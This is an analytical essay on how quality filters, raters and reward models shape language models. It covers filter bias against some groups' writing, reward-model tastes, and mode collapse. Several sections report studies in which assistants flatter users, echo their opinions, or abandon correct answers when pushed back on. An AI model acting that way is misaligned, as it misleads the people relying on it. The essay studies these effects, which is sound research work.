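This part of the audit included only sentences that had already triggered at least one of the four filters. Among those sentences, the ones about transgender people were more likely to contain a word on this list, but the table doesn't show that the list removes 77% of all sentences about transgender people. The differences also vary by filter. The other word list, which contains slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two toxicity classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the Central American sentences.

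Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This suggests the filters remove a lot of harmless text, but the 88.5% figure isn't an error rate for the web, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed and only two people reviewed it.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic text remains after quality filtering, so developers who want to remove both junk and abuse tend to use these harm filters as well. A group whose writing scores poorly on both types of filter loses text to both.

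### The defense: filtered text makes more capable models

Developers filter training data for quality because doing so improves their models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained with and without a quality filter. Filtering improved question answering in every subject area except books, even though it left less data to train on.

In that comparison, the filter gave academic and biomedical text some of its lowest scores, yet the model improved most on questions in those areas. This also weakens the critics' natural assumption that a model must get worse at whatever the filter removes. Removing junk can evidently help a model more than losing some relevant pages hurts it. The same might be true of dialects or regions, but improvement on biomedical questions can't establish that.

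The benefit depends on how strict the filter is. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text filtered at six levels of strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents. Every model got 40 gigabytes of filtered text, so stricter filtering didn't mean less training data. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. On almost every task, the strictest filter didn't produce the best model. GPT-3's developers had filtered more strictly still, discarding about 98.7% of their data.

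Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize it hard. To test this, Gao counted how many of the remaining documents resembled books or medical abstracts. If the filter were selecting good writing in general, their share should have risen as the filter got stricter. But the share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Medical text declined even earlier, and accuracy on medical questions fell soon afterwards. A mild filter seems to remove mostly junk, while a strict one also removes good writing of kinds it doesn't favor.

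Less strict filtering can avoid some of this loss. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on qualities such as educational value, then trained a model to score each document based on those comparisons. They then trained language models, each on 30 billion tokens, using different methods to choose the tokens from a pool of 260 billion.

| How they chose the text | Average on ten tasks |
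|---|---|
| At random | 45.0 |
| Highest educational value only | 40.2 |
| Sampled, with higher-rated text more likely | 46.8 |

Keeping only the highest-rated text gave worse results than not selecting at all. The version that worked used exponential weights, as in the reward-weighted methods described earlier, and kept some lower-rated text. Developers who care only about benchmarks and critics who care about whose writing is kept therefore both have reason to avoid very strict cuts.

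The case for filtering may also weaken as computing gets cheaper. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw web text, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter when trained for long enough, even though the tests measured how well the models predicted cleaner text, including educational pages.

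Mohri and colleagues think this happens because large models can learn something even from bad pages. When they added documents with the words in random order, large models improved with enough training, presumably because the scrambled pages still showed which words go together. They estimate that training on an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. No known training run is close to that, so filtering will remain worthwhile for some time. But their results suggest that filtering is more a way to save computing power than a requirement for a good model.

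### What the score picks out

Nait Saada and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether these filters select text that resembles the reference texts. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections, using several reference sets. Scores on school science questions generally rose as the filter got stricter. If the selected pages also became more similar to the reference texts, the models should have become better at predicting those texts.

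With most reference sets, stricter filtering improved prediction of the reference texts at first and then made it worse. For two of them, the strictest selections gave worse results than no filtering. This happens because the formula gives a page a high score when its type is common among the reference texts and rare on the web, so pages like the more ordinary reference texts score low. When the researchers split one reference set into tenths by score, stricter filtering kept improving prediction of the highest-scoring tenth but made prediction of the lowest-scoring tenth much worse.

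*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that training on the filtered web text sometimes worked better than training on the reference texts themselves, apparently because the filter also avoids the noisier part of the reference set. This complicates the critics' account, because a model trained on the filtered pages moves toward whatever distinguishes some of the reference writers' work from everyone else's, rather than simply becoming more like those writers.

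Nait Saada and colleagues then proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. They argue that if one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does. This mostly held when they made text worse by scrambling its word order, but not when they used the classifier's scores to separate clean text from dirty. They conclude that the score captures something closer to similarity in style or subject. The test is demanding, since good text doesn't have to help a model predict spam, but the contrast with scrambled text is informative.

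The scores also reflect accidental features. One of their classifiers, which used chat-style instruction data as its reference, scored shorter texts higher, whereas the GPT-3 filter scored longer ones higher. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that the classifier behind DCLM, another widely used corpus, gave non-English websites a median score of 0.289 and English ones 0.001. This did little harm to DCLM's developers, who remove non-English pages before they use the classifier, but someone who applied it to a multilingual crawl could end up with a very odd selection.

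A quality filter's bias depends on its reference texts and on the pages the classifier compares them with, so it doesn't always favor the educated English-speaking mainstream. A developer has to measure the bias for each filter.

### Whether the missing text changes a model's values

Most of the evidence against quality filters is about the training data. It shows that filters are more likely to remove some people's writing, which is a reasonable complaint in itself if a model then understands those people less well. The claim that filtering also changes the model's stances, priorities or attitudes to risk is a separate one, and testing it requires comparing models that differ only in the filter.

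The studies by Gao, Wettig, Mohri and Nait Saada all trained such models, but they measured accuracy or prediction. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which trained German models on strictly filtered text, states that it didn't test them for demographic bias. It adds that training on the same educational pages many times could amplify any biases they contain.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports indirect evidence from a test of a model derived from one trained on C4. The test had 294,000 questions, each asking which of two people from different ethnic groups had done something good or bad. The model tended to favor "Jewish" and disfavor "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A filter that changes the mix of news sources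 could therefore change what a model associates with each group. But this is a correlation in one model, and nobody retrained it on a different mix to test whether its associations would change.

Two studies come closer. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared models trained on text selected by different versions of a filter. It concludes that extending an English filter to other languages doesn't in itself introduce regional or cultural bias, provided the English filter is unbiased, which the critics dispute. Tice and colleagues did test behavior, but they filtered out texts about AI, not low-scoring pages. Among their models that were also trained on texts about well-behaved AI, this filtering made little difference to scores for "Dark Triad" personality traits, such as narcissism.

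Researchers could test this view directly by training three models on equal amounts of text from the same crawl. The first would get a random sample, the second the highest-scoring tenth, and the third the highest-scoring tenth within each topic and region. After identical fine-tuning, researchers could ask all three the same contested questions. If the second model's stances differed from the first's, the filter would be responsible. If the third model kept the benchmark gains without the change in stances, developers would have a fairly easy remedy.

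Researchers could usefully test whether quality filtering shifts a model's political stance. In the school newspaper study, papers in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016 had lower scores. The correlation was −0.33, the strongest of the local correlations reported. If web pages follow the same pattern, strict filtering removes more writing from conservative communities than from liberal ones. This might still have little effect on a finished assistant's stances, because Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets them. Fine-tuning would have a harder time correcting a lack of knowledge about how people in those places talk and live, since a few thousand example answers can't replace millions of missing pages.

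## The view that top ratings carry the raters' tastes

After pretraining, raters and reward models take over selection from quality filters, and "best" then means what the raters liked. Raters like accurate and useful answers, but they also have tastes. Critics argue that training on the answers they rate highest spreads the tastes of a small group to everyone who uses the model. Good evidence supports part of this argument, although some of the tastes are not the raters' own.

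### The people behind InstructGPT

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The team selected contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful or sensitive text and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task, so hiring already favored people who judged answers as the researchers did. The researchers also wrote the rating instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

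Pairs of these raters agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, that would mean each rater picked the group's preferred answer about 84% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, so roughly one label in six would go against the group's preference. A reward model learns from many such labels, so individual raters' quirks mostly cancel out, but the tastes they share do not.

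Ouyang and colleagues tested how widely the raters shared the same tastes. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. A second set of contractors, who hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first set did. So InstructGPT had learned more than the habits of particular raters. But both sets came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

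The researchers acknowledged that the procedure matches the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They added that OpenAI's customers had written most of the prompts, and that for most of the project those customers were selected from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

InstructGPT hedged a lot, and the researchers suspect it learned this from raters, who were instructed to reward humility about uncertain claims. The instruction was sensible, but the model applied it to a question with an obvious answer. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

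### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

Selection shifts the average level of an unscored trait by the trait's covariance with the weights that answers receive. A taste that barely affects any single comparison can therefore change the training data a lot when only top-rated answers are kept.

Suppose raters pick the tidier of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A standard reward model treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other, so it learns to give tidy answers a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Now suppose half the answers in a pool are tidy and all are equally good in other ways. Best-of-10 selection keeps the highest-scoring of ten sampled answers. It returns a tidy answer unless all ten are untidy, so 99.9% of the selected answers are tidy. The slight preference becomes a near-certainty because selection always takes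 the highest score, however small its lead.

Differences in quality weaken this effect. If quality adds normally distributed variation to the scores, with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 10 answers raises the share of tidy answers from 50% to only about 58%, and three rounds raise it to about 66%. A shared taste should therefore matter most when answers are otherwise hard to rank, as with requests for advice or opinions.

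### Where reward models and people part ways

A reward model can also favor certain features more strongly than the people it learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to increase that feature while changing as little else as possible. They then had the model reverse the change to produce the comparison answers, so that both versions had been through the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose chatbots acting as judges.

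The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and at −0.12 with people's, meaning that people slightly preferred less of it.

The people in this test had not rated the reward models' training data, so the gap could partly reflect different tastes in the two groups. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked a sample of 2,500 training comparisons. For length, flattery and vagueness, human preferences in the training data were much like those in the test, so different tastes are an unlikely explanation for those three features. The training data did favor lists and jargon. When only one of two answers had the feature, the original raters picked that answer 65.5% of the time for lists and 54.4% for jargon. The reward models' choices matched the test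 raters' fairly well on lists, which both groups of raters liked, but differed on more than half of the jargon pairs. A lean of about four points in the data may be enough for a reward model to learn that jargon is a sign of quality.

The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or somewhat less, but their choices differed from people's on about 41% of individual pairs. The chatbot judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a chatbot judge to save money may therefore get more flattery.

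The researchers also tried to correct the problem by adding training comparisons in which the losing answer had more of the unwanted feature. This cut overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had not overvalued it to begin with and the new data pushed them further from people's choices.

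Reward models also favor some values over others. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of answers that leaned toward opposite positions on items from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and rewrote each answer in 16 styles. When given no information about the user, the reward models and judges they tested tended to favor secular answers and wordy, confident ones.

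Telling the model what the user wants helps only partly. The best model picked the right answer less than 75% of the time when given a full profile of about 200 statements about a user's values plus four style preferences. Accuracy was above 99% with only the relevant statements, but a very high figure was expected because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under that condition. When values and style pointed to different answers, the models tended to follow style.

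Dialect is another trait that raters may never have meant to score. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), by Mire and colleagues, reports that reward models are biased against African American Language. Many quality filters also score that dialect lower, so a filter can remove writing in it from the pretraining data, and a reward model can later rank answers written in it lower.

### Tastes that come from the base model

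Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the language model's value biases carry over to the reward model.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then looked up the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

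Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. If the ranks followed bell curves, a word's rank from the family that ranked it higher overall would be above a rank from the other family about 61% of the time. The top of the list matters most for selection. The Gemma models' ten highest-ranked words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten also had more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin, averaging 3.7 to 2.3.

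These ten reward models came from developers who used different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and used the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed constant. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both others after 100,000. The same leanings appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any human had rated their answers.

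This is strong evidence that some of a reward model's values don't come from the raters, because the raters were the same for both models. It is weaker evidence about finished assistants, because one-word answers leave out most of what people ask for and the researchers trained only models of two and three billion parameters. But when they compared the original Llama and Gemma models directly, the preference for "freedom" over "love" generally grew with model size, so larger reward models may also have the problem.

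A reward model is built on a pretrained model, so a developer who wants to know why it scores certain answers highly has to look at its pretraining as well as its raters. The choices behind a quality filter could also affect training twice, first through the text a model learns from and later through a reward model built on that model. Nobody in this work tested the second route.

### The case that human preferences cause sycophancy

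Sycophancy is a good test of how far the raters are responsible, because it seems so natural to trace it to them. People like it when others agree with them, so they rate agreeable answers highly, and a model trained on those ratings learns to agree.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues gave the best-known evidence for this account in 2023. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI* (2026), all five assistants they tested were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks, and human preference data tended to favor answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. The 2026 paper suggests a possible reason, which is that a low rating can mean an answer was wrong or that it was unpleasant to read, and a single reward number doesn't separate the two.

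The 2023 evidence shows that assistants flatter and that the ratings reward flattery, but it doesn't show that the ratings caused the flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) supplied part of the missing argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference optimization with a reward model.) They proved that sycophancy rises under best-of-n exactly when agreement with a false belief has a positive covariance with the weights. This result applies the general rule for unscored traits to sycophancy.

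In their analysis of how the bias gets into the reward model, raters can favor agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favors correction, because the average of the log-odds determines which kind of answer gets the higher mean score. Suppose raters make ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 1% do, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous. The log-odds are +0.41 nine times and −4.60 once, which average to about −0.09. The reward model therefore gives correction the higher mean score, even though an average of 54% of raters preferred agreement.

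Shapira and colleagues then measured real reward models. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n, which picks the top-scoring of n answers, made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

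The experiment shows that a tilt in the reward model changes behavior in the predicted direction. It can't show that the tilt came from raters, because public reward models may have inherited some of it from their base models, as they do with other values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the question. If so, having someone else rate the answers should reduce the bias, and testing this would help show whether raters are a source of it.

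### How much the ratings favor agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) start from the premise that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They took three public collections of human comparisons, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, and graded how strongly each answer supported that claim. The grading model matched the majority view of three researchers on 275 of 299 test items.

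In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website. To study differences in values, Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing answer, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

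| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings favor agreement only weakly, and often where agreement is right. This narrows the 2023 account considerably. The term "human preferences" is also too broad, because Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored support for invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavored it. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the two collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

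"Weakly" needs qualification, though. Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% lean is larger than the 55% in the example of the tidy answers, and selection can make it much stronger. The researchers also note that a model could learn to link agreement with reward from valid claims and then agree with invalid ones. They didn't train any model on these collections, so their audit doesn't show whether that happens.

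They did run a training experiment, but its ratings came from an automated judge with written instructions. They picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one stressing the value and the other its opposite. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on a 3-billion-parameter model, all 20 versions trained with instructions that stressed the value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%.

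The researchers chose those 20 values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can teach sycophancy, but not how often they do. It also suggests that some of what looks like the raters' taste comes from whoever writes their instructions, as InstructGPT's hedging did.

### When sycophancy appears in training

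Yang and colleagues dispute the 2023 account more directly. They used the three sycophancy measures described earlier to test three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Each cell below gives the sycophancy scores, in percent, after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
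| Switches to a wrong answer under pushback | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference optimization, the step that trains on ratings, raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. If ratings were the main cause, this step should have brought the largest increase. The largest increases on the flattery test came during supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in echoing opinions (11.7 points) came after preference optimization, in a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

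Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that was linked to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Preference and fine-tuning examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were fine-tuning sets. In the preference data, the preferred answers still scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families, so the older account is at least partly right about what the ratings contain.

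This is good evidence about when sycophancy appears in these models, but much weaker evidence about where it comes from. As the researchers note, stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Raters at another company could have taught one of those models to flatter, and that model could then have written the demonstrations that taught SmolLM3. As a first check, the researchers scored a collection of human preferences from Stanford and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than the other data did. That is slight evidence against this explanation, but the check didn't cover the private ratings that the stronger models learned from.

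### Sycophancy from data that doesn't contain any

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, got a very different result for one of the same models. They tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged it with lines such as "Are you sure?" The model gave up the right answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimization. Yang and colleagues had measured an increase of only 3.3 points at the preference optimization stage.

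The tests probably explain the difference. Yang and colleagues asked math and medical questions, then raised increasingly forceful objections, some with citations. Their fine-tuned model already gave way about 60% of the time, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues used shorter and often milder challenges. But Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic at this stage in both sets of tests.

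The data behind OLMo 3's increase reflected hardly any human taste. For about half the comparisons, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected one, assuming that the larger model's answer would usually be better. GPT-4.1 judged nearly all the rest. On the pushback test, the larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

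Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on only the comparisons between the two Qwen models, and it gave sycophantic answers 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels on the same questions and answers, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the figure fell to 0.6%. They repeated the training with 15 pairs of models from three families. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

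The researchers found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, which contradicts the usual explanation that preferred answers agree more. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't help, so the signal must be spread thinly across the data.

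Swapping the labels gives the strongest causal evidence on sycophancy, because nothing else changed. But that evidence covers only 7-billion-parameter models and one kind of sycophancy. It doesn't show where the larger Qwen model got the trait, which may also have come from human ratings at some earlier stage.

Highly rated answers carry the traits of their writers, which are now often models, as well as the tastes of their raters. Training only on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that came from also training against the rejected ones. A more representative panel of raters would probably not have prevented the transfer, because the answers show almost no sign of the trait. Blank and colleagues instead suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

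## Whether selection narrows what a model says

Training on top-rated answers can also make a model's answers more alike. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002, the closest early case, on human-written demonstrations and on model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Keeping only those model-written answers was top-q selection with the highest possible cutoff.

### text-davinci-002 and the number 97

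In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* by janus described odd patterns in text-davinci-002's answers, before OpenAI had explained how it made the model. When asked "are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, and it gave many of the words in that reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while an older model, davinci, only slightly favored 42.

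These patterns were hard to disrupt. When janus changed words in the middle of the answer about bugs, the model followed the change for a while and then usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves. Raising the temperature, which makes each choice of token more random, made little difference at 1.4 and produced nonsense at 1.9. But the model gave a much more even spread of numbers when the prompt looked like a Python programming session. So it could still vary its answers, but ordinary requests didn't bring this out.

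janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and many readers assumed the same for months. Then it emerged that OpenAI had not used that method on text-davinci-002 at all. This makes the case more relevant to selection, though it isn't a clean test. The samples rated 7 out of 7 came from a mix of earlier trained models, and if some of those had been through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 may have copied their narrowness.

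The effect was also uneven. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 replication, found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, had no preference for 97 when asked for a random number. Across four such prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. janus had also found that a story about a chatbot's lawyer kept ending with the narrator leaving. The replication got the same ending from the older davinci in six of ten tries, but at a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive.

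The replication suggests that fine-tuning may narrow a model more than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The writer gwern disagreed in a comment. Gwern had spent hours writing poetry with both models, found text-davinci-003 much narrower than the other, and suspected that the replication had measured the wrong thing.

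*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) compared whole stories written by three OpenAI models. Each model wrote 1,458 stories, for a total of 4,374, from prompts that varied the imagined author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the most repetitive and reused names such as Amara whoever the imagined author was. This fits the idea that more tuning makes a model's output less varied. But the study included neither text-davinci-002 nor a base model, and OpenAI changed several things between the three models, so the result can't show that selection caused the repetition.

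### Four kinds of variety

People disagree about this partly because they measure different things. A model can vary its wording, its ideas, its viewpoints or its ways of solving a problem, and it can lose one kind of variety while keeping another.

| Kind of variety | A way to measure it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Count the different word sequences across answers | One idea in many phrasings scores high |
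| Ideas | Convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and average the distances | Answers to one question look similar even when their ideas differ |
| Viewpoints | Classify each answer as for, neutral or against | Works only where the possible stances are known |
| Working solutions | Sample k answers and check whether at least one is right (pass@k) | Works only where answers can be checked, and lucky guesses count |

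Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the base version of Olmo 3 with Think, a version trained to reason before answering. On story prompts, Think's answers varied more in wording but less in ideas. The wording score rose from 0.23 in the base version to 0.80 in Think, while the average distance between ideas fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

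On contested questions, Think's answers had become far closer in meaning by the embedding measure, but they still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or incoherence.

Token entropy, which the replication used, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It misleads because it counts every word choice equally, even those that change nothing important. Suppose one model always writes a story that ends in a wedding, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 20 points. It can produce about a million different texts, and its entropy is 20 bits. Another model picks one of 16 equally likely, very different plots and tells each in fixed words, which gives 4 bits. By this measure the first model is five times as varied, although a reader would say it has only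 one story. gwern's comment made a similar point, citing a model whose stories all ended in wedding parties.

### What might cause the narrowing

One possible cause of narrowing is the cut itself. A strict cut removed all advice to leave the job from the small bakery pool, but in a large pool it barely narrows a trait that isn't scored. When answers are scored only as pass or fail, every passing answer gets the same weight, so the right answers keep their original proportions and only the variety among wrong answers is lost. A single cut should therefore narrow the answers severely only where a few score clearly higher than the rest.

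Selection is more dangerous when it is repeated. In 2024, Damien Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop in which people pick their favorites from a model's output and developers train the next model on those picks. They proved that this pushes the average reward toward its maximum, and that including real data in every round can keep the loop stable.

Real data can keep the bakery answers varied. If they are repeatedly weighted by score alone, the top answer eventually replaces the others. But if half of each round's training data comes from the original ten answers, the top answer's share settles at about 20%, and even "No." keeps about 5%.

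A third explanation concerns raters' taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. To look for this in ratings, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that a base model considered more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They described the reward as

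reward = true quality + α · log p,

where p is the base model's probability for the answer, and estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. After standard preference training, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p^γ · exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. When α is positive, γ is above 1, so among equally good answers the common ones become even more common.

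The size of the effect is less certain. Suppose two jokes are equally good, the first is four times as common as the second, and β is 0.1. If α is 0.57, γ is 6.7, and training makes the first joke about 11,000 times as common as the second. But *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, correcting for this lowers γ to about 1.3, and the first joke becomes only about six times as common as the second. Familiar answers may also be clearer, which is a good reason to rate them higher. The bias is probably real, but I doubt it causes mode collapse on its own.

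The last possible cause is the training objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the excess weight on majority opinions to the KL penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives both equally often. The reward model learns a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training with β, the strength of the penalty, at 0.1 multiplies that difference by ten, so the model that best meets the objective gives answer A 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters, but the stronger penalty leaves less room to improve the answers.

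### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

To separate these causes, researchers need to know when variety disappears. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at each stage of training for three versions of Olmo 3, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in the variety of ideas as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
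|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before it was trained on comparisons or rewards. Two other models wrote all of the roughly 2.3 million examples used in that fine-tuning. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, but its fine-tuning used examples from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests the range of sources matters a good deal, though some of the recovery could come just from retraining a narrow model on new data.

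However, broader data didn't help in the end. Preference optimization removed much of the variety Instruct had recovered, and both versions finished with roughly a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how much variety it ends up with.

Typicality bias in human raters can't have directly caused Instruct's drop during preference optimization, because models supplied nearly all of the comparisons. Human taste could still have contributed indirectly, since people's ratings helped train GPT-4.1, which judged many of the pairs. The two models that wrote Think's examples may also have been narrow already, as may text-davinci-002's teachers.

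RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much. Its developers rewarded the base model directly, without first fine-tuning it on examples and without a KL penalty. But RL-Zero was much weaker than Think, solving between 50% and 61% of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93%.

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety compared with supervised fine-tuning, both among answers to one question and across answers to different questions. Instruct fits that pattern, but nearly all of Think's loss of variety had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

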